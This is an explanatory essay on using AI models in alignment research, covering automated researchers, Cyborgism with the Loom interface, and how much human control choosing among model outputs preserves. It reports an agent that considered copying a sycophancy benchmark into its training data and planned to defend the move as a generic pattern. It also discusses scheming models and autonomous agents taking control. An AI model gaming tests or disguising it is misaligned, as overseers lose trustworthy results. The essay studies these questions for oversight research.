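# Human-AI collaboration in alignment research and whether it preserves human control

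## What it means to do alignment research with AI models

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and test whether they do. One researcher might train a language model to stop flattering its users, while another might look for signs that a model behaves well only when someone is testing it. Researchers now do much of this work with language models, the same kind of system they study. The models write code for experiments, read transcripts, suggest hypotheses and sometimes run a study from start to finish. Whether people still control the conclusions depends on the kind of work, the kind of model, and who checks which parts.

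The goal of alignment research is less settled than the name suggests. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), a position paper, describes three concepts of alignment and argues that the same intervention can advance one and set back another. It also argues that researchers should distinguish the ideal from the "alignment proxies" that experiments measure, such as a score on an honesty test. The difference matters a good deal when an AI model is working to raise the score.

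### Empirical, conceptual and direct work

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work by what each kind would need before AI could take it over.

*Empirical* research means designing and running experiments once the aim is set. For example, a team trains several copies of a model on different data and sees which copy lies least on a given test. *Conceptual* research means working out what the aim should be and how to measure progress towards it. For instance, the results of an honesty test depend on whether researchers count a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training as lying or merely wrong. *Direct* alignment work makes a particular system better, for example by searching a forthcoming model's training data for material that would reward deception. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical work to science and direct work to engineering,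 and concedes that the categories blur.

In this scheme, Cotton-Barratt classifies the design of tests and metrics as conceptual work. This is odd because empirical researchers usually do it themselves, and it is often the hardest part of their job. An AI agent can run experiments and score them on a metric that somebody else has chosen, but choosing the metric is harder to automate because no reliable signal shows whether the choice was good.

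### Base models, assistants and agents

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in books, articles, code and web forums. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the standard term *base model* for a model that has had only this training. A base model continues the text it is given. For example, if it is given the first half of a forum thread, it produces a plausible second half, including the participants' quarrels and writing styles.

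An *assistant* is what most people know as a chatbot. Developers can make a rough one by formatting the input as a dialogue, so that the most likely continuation is a helpful reply; one early method put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. They then train the model further on dialogues, reinforcing the replies they prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an *agent* as a system that pursues goals, often ones that users state in plain language, with tools such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer.

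Suppose a researcher wants to make a model flatter people less. With a base model, the researcher can write the opening of a paper on the subject, have the model continue it a dozen times, and keep the best passages. Cyborgism, a 2023 proposal for speeding up alignment research, builds on this way of working. With an assistant, the researcher asks for ideas and gets a list. With an agent, the researcher hands over a goal, a small model to train and a budget of computing time, and returns the next day to a trained model and a write-up. The AI does more between human decisions, from writing a paragraph with a base model to a day's work with an agent.

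### Who asks, who works, who judges

Collaboration between researchers and AI models is more usefully described by who sets the question, who produces the work and who judges it than by the type of model. A researcher can use a powerful agent just to tidy up a spreadsheet, so the type of model does not determine the working arrangement.

| Arrangement | Sets the question | Produces the work | Judges the work |
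|---|---|---|---|
| Model as tool | Person | Person, with the model supplying pieces on request | Person, piece by piece |
| Model as thinking partner | Person, though the exchange may change the question | Both, in turns | Person, by keeping, editing or rejecting |
| Agent under step-by-step supervision | Person | Agent | Person, at checkpoints |
| Agent judged only by its results | Person, usually as a score to raise | Agent | A test that people fixed beforehand |

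*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a similar range with five roles for the user, and specifies the control each role leaves. An operator controls the plan and calls on the agent for help when needed, which matches the model as tool. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan and take over its work at any moment, as with a thinking partner. Step-by-step supervision covers the next two roles, consultant and approver. A consultant cannot take over, but can comment, pause the agent and ask it to repeat a step. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for something consequential, and Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve requests without scrutiny. An observer can read the logs and press an off switch. Judging an agent only by its results is close to the observer role, except that the person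 also chose the test and can discard the result.

(The vocabulary in this area is a trap. On another scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the "consultant" is the AI.)

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A laboratory with a very capable agent can still make it stop for review after every experiment. But these reviews take somebody's time, which explains much of the drift towards the bottom of the table.

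One team can use several arrangements in the same week. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote most of their code by hand at the start of 2025, and that by the end of the year the company's model Claude wrote almost all of it. By then Claude also ran standard procedures mostly by itself, read most of the transcripts, and had passed the alignment team's interview for research brainstorming. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which measures how much they value the tools rather than how good the research is. Leike adds that decisions of research taste take up only a small fraction of the team's time. Those decisions may still account for a large share of the consequences.

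### Tasks that people can and cannot check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sorts research tasks by how well people can judge the output, starting from Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks.

A *crisp* task is easy to check, because it has clear criteria and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Writing the code for an experiment is one example, because a colleague can run the code and see whether it computes the right thing.

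A *fuzzy* task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about what counts as good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, most readers of a chat transcript could tell whether the model gave in to the user, at least in clear cases, though few could write down the rule they applied.

A *hard-to-supervise* task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps when their errors are random, but only adds confidence when they share a blind spot. The main example in Bowkis and colleagues' paper is the overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that a new model is not *scheming*, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a model is not scheming, but all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models work. Together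 they are much weaker evidence than ten independent studies would be, and a reviewer who misses the connection will be much too confident that the model is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues rely mostly on historical evidence that human judgement fails in this way. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to drop it. Physics corrected itself in this case, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has no safe way to do the same, since nobody can release a possibly dangerous model just to see what happens. This is a serious argument, but it is an analogy and doesn't measure how often alignment researchers misjudge their evidence.

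Tasks also don't divide neatly into clear-cut ones and ones that need judgement. In red teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour, the success rate an agent reports depends on decisions about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test scenario and how to interpret an ambiguous response, so the task is less clear-cut than the rate makes it look.

Leike accepts that automated alignment research as a whole is a hard fuzzy task, but still thinks much of it can go ahead because researchers have found ways to measure parts of it. In automated auditing, for example, one model tries to get another to misbehave, and a third grades the transcript. Leike calls this the best alignment metric available, though a very imperfect one. A metric gives the agent a clearly defined task, but choosing the metric is still a fuzzy problem, and for now people make that choice.

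### How AI labour became the plan

The idea of giving alignment research to AI predates the systems that can do it. In March 2022, while working at OpenAI, Leike proposed a "minimal viable product for alignment" on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In software start-ups, a minimal viable product is the least a company can build that is already useful. Leike's version was an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors, so that people would not have to solve the whole problem themselves.

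OpenAI made the idea company strategy that August. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set out three lines of work: training AI on human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate other AI, and training AI to do alignment research. Human researchers would spend more and more of their effort reviewing AI systems' research, until the company could "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor".

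OpenAI stated that its plan assumes evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. The post's best evidence on assisted evaluation came from a summarising task, where critical comments written by a model raised the number of flaws people found by 50% on average. But people can check a summary against its source, whereas an overall safety assessment has no source text, so the result provides little evidence about the tasks where the premise is most doubtful. OpenAI also acknowledged a more serious possible problem, that the least capable model that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use if it were not properly aligned.

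In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by first building a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level. By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and wrote that such a researcher was "in sight".

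The usual reason for using AI models in alignment research is that human research time is scarce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so every hour spent on a well-specified problem is taken from the vaguer ones that most need human judgement. Models are also much cheaper by the hour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid human researchers $150 an hour, compared with roughly $4 an hour in model fees, excluding computing time for experiments, for an automated alignment researcher. This is an agent that proposes, runs and analyses experiments by itself. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, adds that if AI speeds up the building of more capable AI while safety work waits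 for people, those people may run out of time.

This reason fits awkwardly with the plan it supports, because reviewing AI labour also takes expert time, the resource that AI labour is supposed to save.

### Three questions about control

Human control, in the sense used here, comes down to three questions:

- Do people's aims set the direction of the work?
- Would people notice a wrong result?
- Could people stop the work or redo it?

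These questions are a working test, not a standard definition. The second and third are about what would happen if something went wrong, so a signature on a report does not answer them. A reviewer can approve every step and still not be in control, if they would have approved a false result just as readily.

We can see where each question comes up in a small project, such as testing whether a training method reduces sycophancy. Chen and colleagues define sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth. They gave agents a real version of this project, using a model with about two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

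Before any training, someone has to decide what to measure, and that choice sets the aim. A careless test for sycophancy might penalize a model every time it changes its answer after a user objects. Training against that test would produce a model that holds its ground even when the user is right. In Chen and colleagues' project, people defined the target behavior and selected several benchmarks, while the agents decided how to train. The agents' methods varied little. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on non-sycophantic answers that it had generated itself, an approach that builds on earlier published work.

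When the score goes up, the team needs a way to tell whether the improvement is real. The rise might be luck, or the training data might resemble the test so closely that the model has learned little beyond the test's format. The model might also have become less sycophantic but worse at arithmetic. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and had another model read each agent's code before training began. One agent considered imitating a sycophancy benchmark by including a user's wrong belief in its training questions, and reasoned that it could defend this as a generic pattern if it varied the wording enough.

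A benchmark score can be misleading even when it was obtained honestly. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues made the agents propose more novel methods. For sycophancy, the winning novel method did at least as well as the ordinary one on the benchmarks the agents were optimising, but did worse in open-ended conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. Someone who read only the benchmark score would have had no reason to avoid the novel method.

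Stopping and redoing work is easy at this scale, because each training run took about half an hour on one processor and the team could delete a bad model and start again. Chen and colleagues also protected people's ability to repeat the work. Every agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any result, and a checking model rejected the paper if it left out a detail readers would need. Stopping and redoing are harder when people already rely on the trained model, or when fifty later experiments have borrowed the method, because someone must first find everything that was built on it.

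## Cyborgism: steering a base model as part of one's own thinking

*Cyborgism* (NicholasKees and janus, 2023) proposes that a researcher write together with a base model, picking among its continuations, editing them, and using the result to think further about alignment. The researcher makes a decision roughly once per paragraph, whereas in Chen and colleagues' project people set the goal and left the agents to work. Connor Leahy of the alignment company Conjecture coined the name. A "cyborg", in this sense, is a person and a model whose joint thinking follows only the person's preferences.

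The post offered an alternative to OpenAI's 2022 plan to hand most alignment work to AI. NicholasKees and janus expected powerful autonomous agents to eventually take control of humanity's future unless people coordinated to stop it. They wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before that happened, and to avoid anything that would hasten it. The second goal is harder because most ways of making a model more useful for research also make it more like an agent.

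### The simulator view

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) in a text. A program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same opening can therefore lead to different continuations, which *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) compares to branching possible worlds.

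The simulator view treats the model as something like the laws of physics for text. The laws of physics govern a chess player but don't have the player's goals. Similarly, a base model can continue a quarrel between two characters with opposite goals without having either goal. Scott Alexander explains in *janus simulators* (2023) that theorists had previously sorted future AI into agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. In September 2022, janus argued that models like GPT were none of these.

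The claim that base models lack goals is based on how they are trained. Training rewards a base model only for predicting text that already exists, so the model gains nothing by making a worse prediction now to make later text easier to predict. *Cyborgism* compares prompting such a model to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball obeys strict laws, but the further it rolls, the harder it is to predict where it will end up.

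*The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, Jozdien and NicholasKees, 2023), a beginner's guide to the method, makes a much weaker claim for the simulator view. It says that such frames are useful because they help people make good predictions, and that they involve no distinctive claims about what the models really are. This is hard to reconcile with the original argument, which depends on base models actually lacking goals.

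### Weaknesses that a person can use

*Cyborgism* lists four traits that make a base model a poor research assistant, and argues that each one helps a person who is steering.

| Trait of the base model | Trouble for an automated assistant | Use to a person who is steering |
|---|---|---|
| No goal of its own | Wanders off the task | Can follow any line of thought without resistance |
| Short memory, limited to the text in front of it | Loses the thread, and builds on its own mistakes | Can start a problem completely afresh, which people find hard |
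| No fixed place in reality | Lacks even today's date unless the text gives it | Can take on many roles and reason from impossible premises |
| High variance | Quality is unreliable | The rare best outputs can be very good |

The person supplies what the model lacks, including an aim, a memory of where the argument was going, and the judgement to discard most of the output. The post suggests that researchers could think of themselves as the model's assistants, keeping an erratic genius on task.

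Variance can be an advantage when a researcher samples many continuations. If one continuation in twenty contains an idea worth keeping, and each is an independent draw, the chance that at least one of *n* continuations contains such an idea is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 23% for five and over 99% for a hundred. A company selling a chatbot cares about the typical answer because that is what most users see, but a researcher who reads a hundred answers can care mainly about the best one, provided they can recognise it.

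NicholasKees and janus preferred base models for this reason. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which reinforces the replies people prefer, makes a model's output less varied, so much that some models refuse to write poems that don't rhyme. *Cyborgism* also argues that RLHF makes models more goal-directed, so everything a researcher reads has passed through the preferences and biases of one character.

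The post argues that alignment researchers don't need many of the fixes RLHF provides, since they don't have to avoid embarrassing headlines. One reader objected in the comments that a model that outputs the claim that men are doctors and women are nurses is wrong about the world, which should worry researchers as well as companies. A researcher who avoids tuned models because of their bland tone may also lose some corrections to the model's errors.

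### The working loop

The fullest description of the method is in janus's appendix to the post. The name is a pseudonym, which the half-joking profile page *Janus* traces to the chat server of the research group EleutherAI in 2020.

The loop starts with a context, the text that the model will continue. A bare question often fails, because a base model may reply with more questions or change the subject. *The Compleat Cybornaut* advises users to demonstrate the kind of text they want and reports particular success with dialogues. A researcher who wants to know what a sycophancy test should measure might therefore write the opening of a forum thread in which two thoughtful people disagree about it. janus also keeps old texts and returns to promising moments in them, which saves writing every prompt from scratch.

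The researcher then has the model produce several continuations and reads them side by side. janus generates them until one is good enough, which takes fewer than 5 on average but sometimes 100 or more. The guide suggests 5 to 10 near the start of a text, for variety, and only one or two further in. The researcher can also adjust the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. The guide recommends values from 0.5 to just above 1 and warns that output above 1.5 is mostly gibberish.

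The researcher then chooses one of the continuations. Suppose that in one, a participant distinguishes between a model that changes its answer because the user gave a reason and one that changes it because the user sounded annoyed. The researcher picks this continuation, cuts a weak last sentence, and types the first half of a new sentence to raise a difficult case. janus's own additions are usually this small, and sometimes a single word. The researcher then generates new continuations from the edited text and chooses again within a paragraph or so.

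The paragraph the researcher chooses becomes part of the context and shifts the probabilities of everything the model writes next, even though the model's weights stay the same. janus calls the procedure "manual iterative rejection sampling". In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing from one distribution and discarding the draws that fail some test, so the remaining draws follow a different distribution. Here the test is the researcher's judgement, which can change from one paragraph to the next.

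Most of the text is on branches that nobody continues. janus's largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300 pages, or 3% of the total.

Usually janus writes very little and steers by choosing among the model's outputs. *Cyborgism* describes the human in such a pair as the only one steering, but readers disputed this in the comments because the model writes all the options.

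### What Loom adds

janus built Loom, an interface for this way of working, after a series of makeshift tools. In 2020 the only public way to use GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, was a text-adventure game called AI Dungeon. The game showed one continuation at a time, and each new attempt took about 15 seconds. It had no way to keep two good continuations, so janus copied branches into linked documents and later into a diagram. The next version was a web page that ran many copies of the game at once and displayed up to a dozen continuations together. Loom followed once janus had direct access to the model.

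Part of the idea for Loom came out of the model's own stories. In one of them, a character interrupted a fight scene to describe a "Loom of Time" for weaving possible futures together. janus steered another character into asking about it, and one of the later branches contained an operating manual for the device. janus had been selecting for text about a problem like their own, but hadn't planned on a manual. (It's a nice example of how much can come out of this process that the person never put in.)

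In Loom, each passage is a node in a tree. A user can generate new passages from any node, move between branches, and edit the text at any point. One view colours tokens by the probability the model gave them, which helps the user see where the text could easily have gone differently.

Reynolds and McDonell used the same probabilities to decide where a tree should fork. In some places the model gives a single next token a probability above 99%, and forcing a different one there produces incoherent text. One of their algorithms draws different tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold, so the tree forks more where several tokens are plausible.

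*Cyborgism* claims that Loom lets people prune mistakes and redirect the text while the model is still producing it. It also claims that people learn how the model behaves, because the branches from one node are a small sample of what the model might have written there. According to janus, this second advantage turned out to be larger.

Reynolds and McDonell tested their prototypes with five users, who wrote stories equivalent to thousands of pages with GPT-3. Three of the five reported a new sense of creative freedom. But when an interface made it easy to generate text and hard to edit or rearrange it, users became passive and relied almost entirely on the model's output. Design flaws could also damage users' sense that the work was theirs. In response, Reynolds and McDonell made editing easier and added free-floating notes and ways to merge branches.

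The finding comes from only five fiction writers, but it is relevant to research because it shows that one person can direct the work while another using the same tool mostly watches. It also raises the question of whether janus, who contributes mostly through selection, is steering the model, since this looks a lot like passive use from the outside.

### The case against automated research assistants

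*Cyborgism* argues that most plans to automate research make the mistake of keeping the existing process and replacing a person with a model, much as the first cars looked like horse-drawn carriages with an engine in place of the horse. For a base model, this means fixing the four traits in the table so that it stays on task, keeps track of a long project, knows its circumstances and seldom fails. An AI that could take control away from people would need all of these abilities too, so developing them for a better research assistant also helps to build a more dangerous agent.

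Another argument is that assistants are useful only for narrow tasks while the flaws remain. Once developers fix them, assistants become very useful, but by then someone is probably close to building an agent that threatens humanity. Researchers would get substantial help for a short period in exchange for having less time to solve the problem.

Genies and oracles don't avoid this. A genie carries out an order and then waits for the next one, but doing this well takes nearly every skill that an agent needs. An oracle only answers questions, but a good one has to try to answer correctly, whereas a base model merely continues the text. It also has to break hard questions into parts, know current facts and be reliable. NicholasKees and janus conclude that an oracle looks much like an agent in a box with a narrow channel to the outside.

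They argue that other people could use the research needed to build a genie or oracle to build agents. They leave open whether a finished genie or oracle would be safer to use than an agent. Their argument is a good one against alignment researchers improving assistants, but a much weaker one against using them. If companies are already building better assistants to sell, a researcher who asks one to check some code adds very little to the danger.

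### Towards a closer coupling of mind and model

The most ambitious part of the proposal is a "neocortex prosthesis", which NicholasKees and janus label extremely speculative. It starts from a theory that the human brain contains a predictive model that learns in roughly the way GPT does. The post describes this as the most tenuous of its claims about the brain and acknowledges that its author has no background in neuroscience.

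If the theory is right, people already have an inner simulator and know some ways to use it. They can imagine what an absent friend would say about a problem, or produce a flood of ideas and discard most of them. They can also imagine that a project has failed and see what explanation comes to mind. The post proposes to extend these habits to an outside model, in steps of increasing strangeness:

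- People learn to use a language model in the ways they already use their imagination.
- Developers build tools like Loom that make this faster and more natural.
- Developers train models further on records of people working this way, perhaps with a personal model for each user.
- People share their personal models, so that groups can think together more closely.
- Brain recordings, eye tracking and augmented-reality displays carry more information between person and model than typed text can.

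The proposal includes training on records of which continuations a person picked and where they stepped in. This conflicts with the reasons for the proposal, because the same records are good training data for a model that picks and steps in by itself. NicholasKees and janus describe the temptation to automate the human's part as one way their plan could go wrong.

### What the method produced

janus worked intensively with GPT-3 for only about six months, and used it occasionally after that. The uses included drafting forum posts from outlines, generating comment sections for those drafts, and developing ideas in dialogue with simulated alignment researchers. It became a running joke that whenever a collaborator suggested an idea, GPT had already suggested it days or months before.

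janus wrote that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was too weak and the work too hard, but janus did come to understand language models better by using it. janus reports having written in 2020 about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering, and having explained why it works, two years before the technique was widely recognized. janus also credits the long hours with GPT-3 for the simulator view and for noticing mode collapse, and expected the skill of steering to carry over to stronger models.

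The essay *language ex machina* is an example of what this method can produce. The OpenAI model code-davinci-002 generated it from a single heading, while a person selected branches in Loom and occasionally made small edits. According to its introduction, not everything in the essay is true and most of its links don't work. That is tolerable in an experimental essay, but a safety argument with invented references would do more harm than good.

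*The Compleat Cybornaut* explains part of the problem by distinguishing domains that are friendly to variance from those that are hostile to it. If a story takes an unexpected turn, the model can continue as though the author intended it. A false claim in a scientific paper makes the text resemble a bad paper, and the model tends to continue it as one. The guide applies the method to moral philosophy, which tolerates some variation. It also reports that users who know little about a subject struggle to write good prompts and catch invented facts, so the method adds most to the thinking of people who already have expertise.

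All of this is personal testimony, mostly from one enthusiastic user who also designed the tool. Nobody compared alignment researchers who used Loom with similar researchers who didn't, and *Cyborgism* concedes that much of its evidence is anecdotal. janus also mentions that other people who spent a lot of time with GPT-3 understood chain-of-thought prompting early, which suggests that the understanding came from long exposure to the model and didn't require Loom or close steering. The testimony is still useful, particularly for learning what the method feels like and which uses seemed promising, but it doesn't show how much the method would speed up alignment research.

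### How the authors thought it could fail

The simplest way cyborgism could fail is by making no real difference. Speeding up existing work a little would not be enough, so NicholasKees and janus hoped for kinds of thinking that neither people nor models could do alone. They accepted that this might be impossible, and that developers who lost touch with users might waste their time on tools nobody needed. Several readers also pointed out that human speed limits the approach.

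Developers of these tools could also fail more subtly, by gradually building agents after all. The post compares this to designing a missile. An engineer can improve the missile's shape and the aiming equipment while leaving all the aiming to the person firing it. But wind is unpredictable, so the engineer can gain a lot of accuracy by handing over a little of the aiming and letting the missile correct its own course. Developers of research tools face many trades like this, and each one looks reasonable by itself. NicholasKees and janus wanted researchers to favour directions where such trades are obvious, and to find forms of usefulness that don't depend on agency, though they admitted that it's hard to imagine what those would look like.

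They worried most about a third failure, in which the tools help *capabilities research* (work that makes AI systems more powerful) as much as they help alignment. Suppose alignment needs ten more years at the current pace, and dangerous agents are eight years away. A tool that doubles the speed of both fields cuts these to five years and four, so the agents still arrive first. The tool has to help alignment more than it helps capabilities, and even then it may leave people less time for other things, such as agreeing on laws.

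There was some reason to hope that a tool for exploring ideas would help alignment research more than capabilities research. In 2023 much alignment research was wordy and philosophical, while capabilities research proceeded by trial and error with quick feedback. But the post also warns against relying on this difference. If capabilities researchers make progress without understanding much about intelligence, better thinking might help them a great deal.

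NicholasKees and janus suggested avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use products. If that was not enough, they would keep the tools private and, if necessary, shut the project down. They expected these barriers to become less reliable as the methods became more effective, since an effective tool is hard to keep within one small community.

The difference between the two fields has since become a weaker safeguard. Chen and colleagues' sycophancy project resembled a capabilities project because it used benchmark scores and short training runs. An agent that can search for a training method that lowers sycophancy can probably also search for one that raises a mathematics score.

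### What has happened to the premises

Some of the reasoning in *Cyborgism* depended on the limits of language models in early 2023. They lost coherence over long documents and made poor assistants, so it made sense to look for a use that didn't require reliability. Agents now carry out experiments lasting many hours, and the claim that models are naturally unsuited to this work no longer holds for systems trained to do it. The separate worry that such training produces more dangerous AI becomes more pressing as agents improve.

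Funding and attention have gone to the approach that the post opposed. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) reports that most of the industry funds work on using existing models to improve and align further ones, and lists a team for automated alignment research at Google DeepMind. Cyborgism has stayed small by comparison. The Alignment Forum's *Cyborgism* sequence contains six posts, including the second part of *Philosophical Cyborg* from June 2023, and LessWrong's topic page *Cyborgism* was still a stub in 2026. *Loom* (celeste, 2023), a version of the interface for the note-taking app Obsidian, has had 6,302 downloads. Some of these are probably repeat downloads by the same people, since 59 versions have been released. Later tools for thinking with a model exist, but Loom's user base is so small that it is unlikely to have sped up either alignment or capabilities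 research very much.

The simulator view has had more influence than the working method. Marks and colleagues credit janus, among others, with the ideas behind their account, in which training after the base-model stage refines one of the many characters that a model can simulate. They leave open whether that character is the only source of goals. The possibilities range from an underlying model that has its own goals and merely plays the assistant to a neutral engine that runs a simulation in which only the character has goals.

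Other evidence suggests that goals may not always stay inside a character. Dumas suggests that, in one of Marks and colleagues' experiments, Claude's persona may have pushed text towards outcomes it preferred even outside the assistant's part of a dialogue. This is only one interpretation, but if it's right, a researcher who branches text from a tuned model is not working with a neutral simulator. Dumas also recalls janus's anecdotes about base models, including stories in which a character declares that whatever is written in a magic book will come true, and then writes in it. The words enter the context and influence the rest of the story, so even a base model with no goals can produce text that steers what comes next.

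People can still combine the old method with newer systems. *The Compleat Cybornaut* suggests using a base model to generate many possible research directions and a tuned model to pursue the best ones, since tuned models reason more reliably and make up less. This keeps the variety that janus valued but drops the original condition that no goal-directed model be involved.

Nicholas Kees Dupuis later described cyborgism as a way to use the "cyborg period" of a skill, when people and AI together outperform either alone. Dupuis expects that once AI systems broadly outperform such teams, people won't be able to protect themselves from AI agents without some form of coordination. Until then, Dupuis suggests, AI could help people oversee other AI systems. Continuing cyborgism past that point would require solving a separate alignment problem, because people would have to trust the system they were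 merging with.

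## How much control choosing among model outputs gives

In Loom, a researcher mostly chooses among passages that a model wrote. NicholasKees and janus nevertheless claim in *Cyborgism* that the researcher is in control "because the human is the only one steering". If they are right, the conclusions are the researcher's own no matter how much of the text comes from a base model. Their claim depends on what counts as steering and on how much a researcher can change the work by choosing among ready-made passages.

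### The dispute over who steers

In the comments on the post, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger raised what he called the most fundamental objection to becoming a cyborg, which is that nobody knows how to say whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of. Dupuis, replying as NicholasKees, agreed that this was important and said the whole point was to work out how to build systems where the person stays fully in control. Answering Krueger's question seemed critical to that, Dupuis added. This position is much weaker than the one in the post, since it treats human control as a goal that the project might miss. The post's list of future work contains a similar admission that intuitions about agency are not well understood, so researchers might build a system where the person is not the source of agency, and for now only their own good judgement would prevent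 it.

Krueger thought that someone who becomes a cyborg without understanding what they are doing could end up in control, under the machine's control, or somewhere in the middle. Another commenter objected to "in the middle" and expected the failure to look less like a power struggle and more like the pair developing goals that neither had before.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher favors elegant arguments because elegance is often a sign of truth. A base model continues the style of its context, so each elegant passage the researcher picks makes the next candidates more elegant. After forty rounds, the researcher has an elegant theory they never set out to defend, even though the model had no aim.

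A third commenter, who was enthusiastic about cyborgism, wrote that the claim about steering contains an important truth but is false when stated unconditionally. Steering also happens inside the model's continuations, for example when a simulated character seems to pursue a goal. If a researcher generates a debate in which one participant is a stubborn advocate, that character will keep bringing the discussion back to its favourite theory. The researcher can cut those passages, but has to notice the pattern first.

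Part of this disagreement is about what "steering" means. NicholasKees and janus describe it as the work of preferences, which nudge a line of thought at critical points so that the nudges add up. If a base model has no preferences, the person is the only one steering, almost by definition. But the model can still determine the general direction of the work, because the person is choosing among outputs the model produced.

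janus seems to have felt this. By janus's account, it was possible to steer the text anywhere without writing a word, but only to constrain so much of it at once, and far more came out than went in. janus called the nature of this control "mysterious", and described the human contribution as "bits of selection". The bits, at least, are easy to count.

### Counting the bits in a choice

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such questions are enough to identify one continuation out of eight, so choosing 1 of 8 supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A predictable choice supplies less, and someone who nearly always picks the first continuation on the screen supplies almost no information.

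The three bits only record which passage the person picked. To find out how much the picking changes the text, suppose that the person has a fixed taste, which can rank any set of passages, and always takes the best of eight. Machine-learning researchers call this *best-of-n sampling*, and usually have a program do the ranking. They measure its effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each text that comes out of the selection, they take the logarithm of how much more probable the selection made it, and then average over those texts. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the result is at most

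ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For eight samples, this gives a shift of at most ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.20 nats (natural-logarithm units), which is about 1.74 bits. To get three bits, the person would have to accept only passages from the top eighth of everything the model might write, and about a third of the time none of the eight candidates is that good.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, gives only an upper bound on the shift. Their example is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a judge who prefers 1. With eight samples the judge almost always gets a 1, but the shift is only about 0.96 bits, and no number of samples can raise it above one bit. The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely repeats an output, which is normally true of whole paragraphs, and the judge's ranking has no ties. A researcher who only sorts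 paragraphs into acceptable and unacceptable creates many ties, and so shifts the text less.

Extra samples have diminishing returns. Doubling their number adds less than one bit, so even a hundred candidates shift the output distribution by at most 5.2 bits. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of *n* samples beats a single fresh sample, on the judge's own scores, at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, which is 89% for eight samples and 99% for a hundred.

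Suppose a researcher uses Loom to build a text of forty paragraphs, choosing each from eight candidates. Assume that each paragraph has 100 tokens and that each token carries 2 bits, meaning the model gave it a probability of about one in four.

| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Forty choices, at most | 40 × 3 | 120 |
| Shift from forty best-of-eight picks by a fixed taste, at most | 40 × 1.74 | about 70 |
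| The finished text | 40 × 100 × 2 | 8,000 |

The researcher's choices supply at most 1.5% of the information in the text.

### Why a few bits can decide the conclusion

The researcher's 1.5% share of the bits doesn't measure their share of the control, because bits measure how improbable a detail is, and improbable details are often unimportant. Most of the 8,000 bits specify wording, such as whether a sentence begins with "for example" or "for instance". Suppose the researcher has to choose, in the sixth paragraph, between the careless sycophancy test, which penalizes every change of answer, and a more careful one. This choice takes one bit, and it determines what every later experiment measures. But a researcher can just as easily use all 120 bits to choose passages that read well, and never notice that the model chose the definition of sycophancy in paragraph six.

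Repeated choices can also lead a text to a conclusion that the model would rarely reach by itself. Suppose it would reach that conclusion once in two million essays. A researcher who generated whole essays and threw away the failures would need about two million attempts. But seven successive choices, each among eight paragraphs, distinguish 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, paths. The researcher could therefore reach the same conclusion after reading 56 paragraphs, provided that one candidate at each step leads towards it and the researcher can tell which one. This helps explain janus's experience, though both conditions are hard to meet, especially when nobody knows the right conclusion in advance.

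Xie, Qi and colleagues turned a similar information count into a score in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024). They calculate how surprising a text is to a model with and without the person's input, and the score is the percentage by which the input reduces that surprise. If a text carries 200 bits without the person's prompt and 150 with it, the score is 25%. In two real conversations, a request to edit a text scored 92.86% and a request for creative writing scored 16.14%. Human annotators agreed with the score about which of two texts had the larger human contribution in 95.93% of 1,500 pairs, but the test included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 percentage points.

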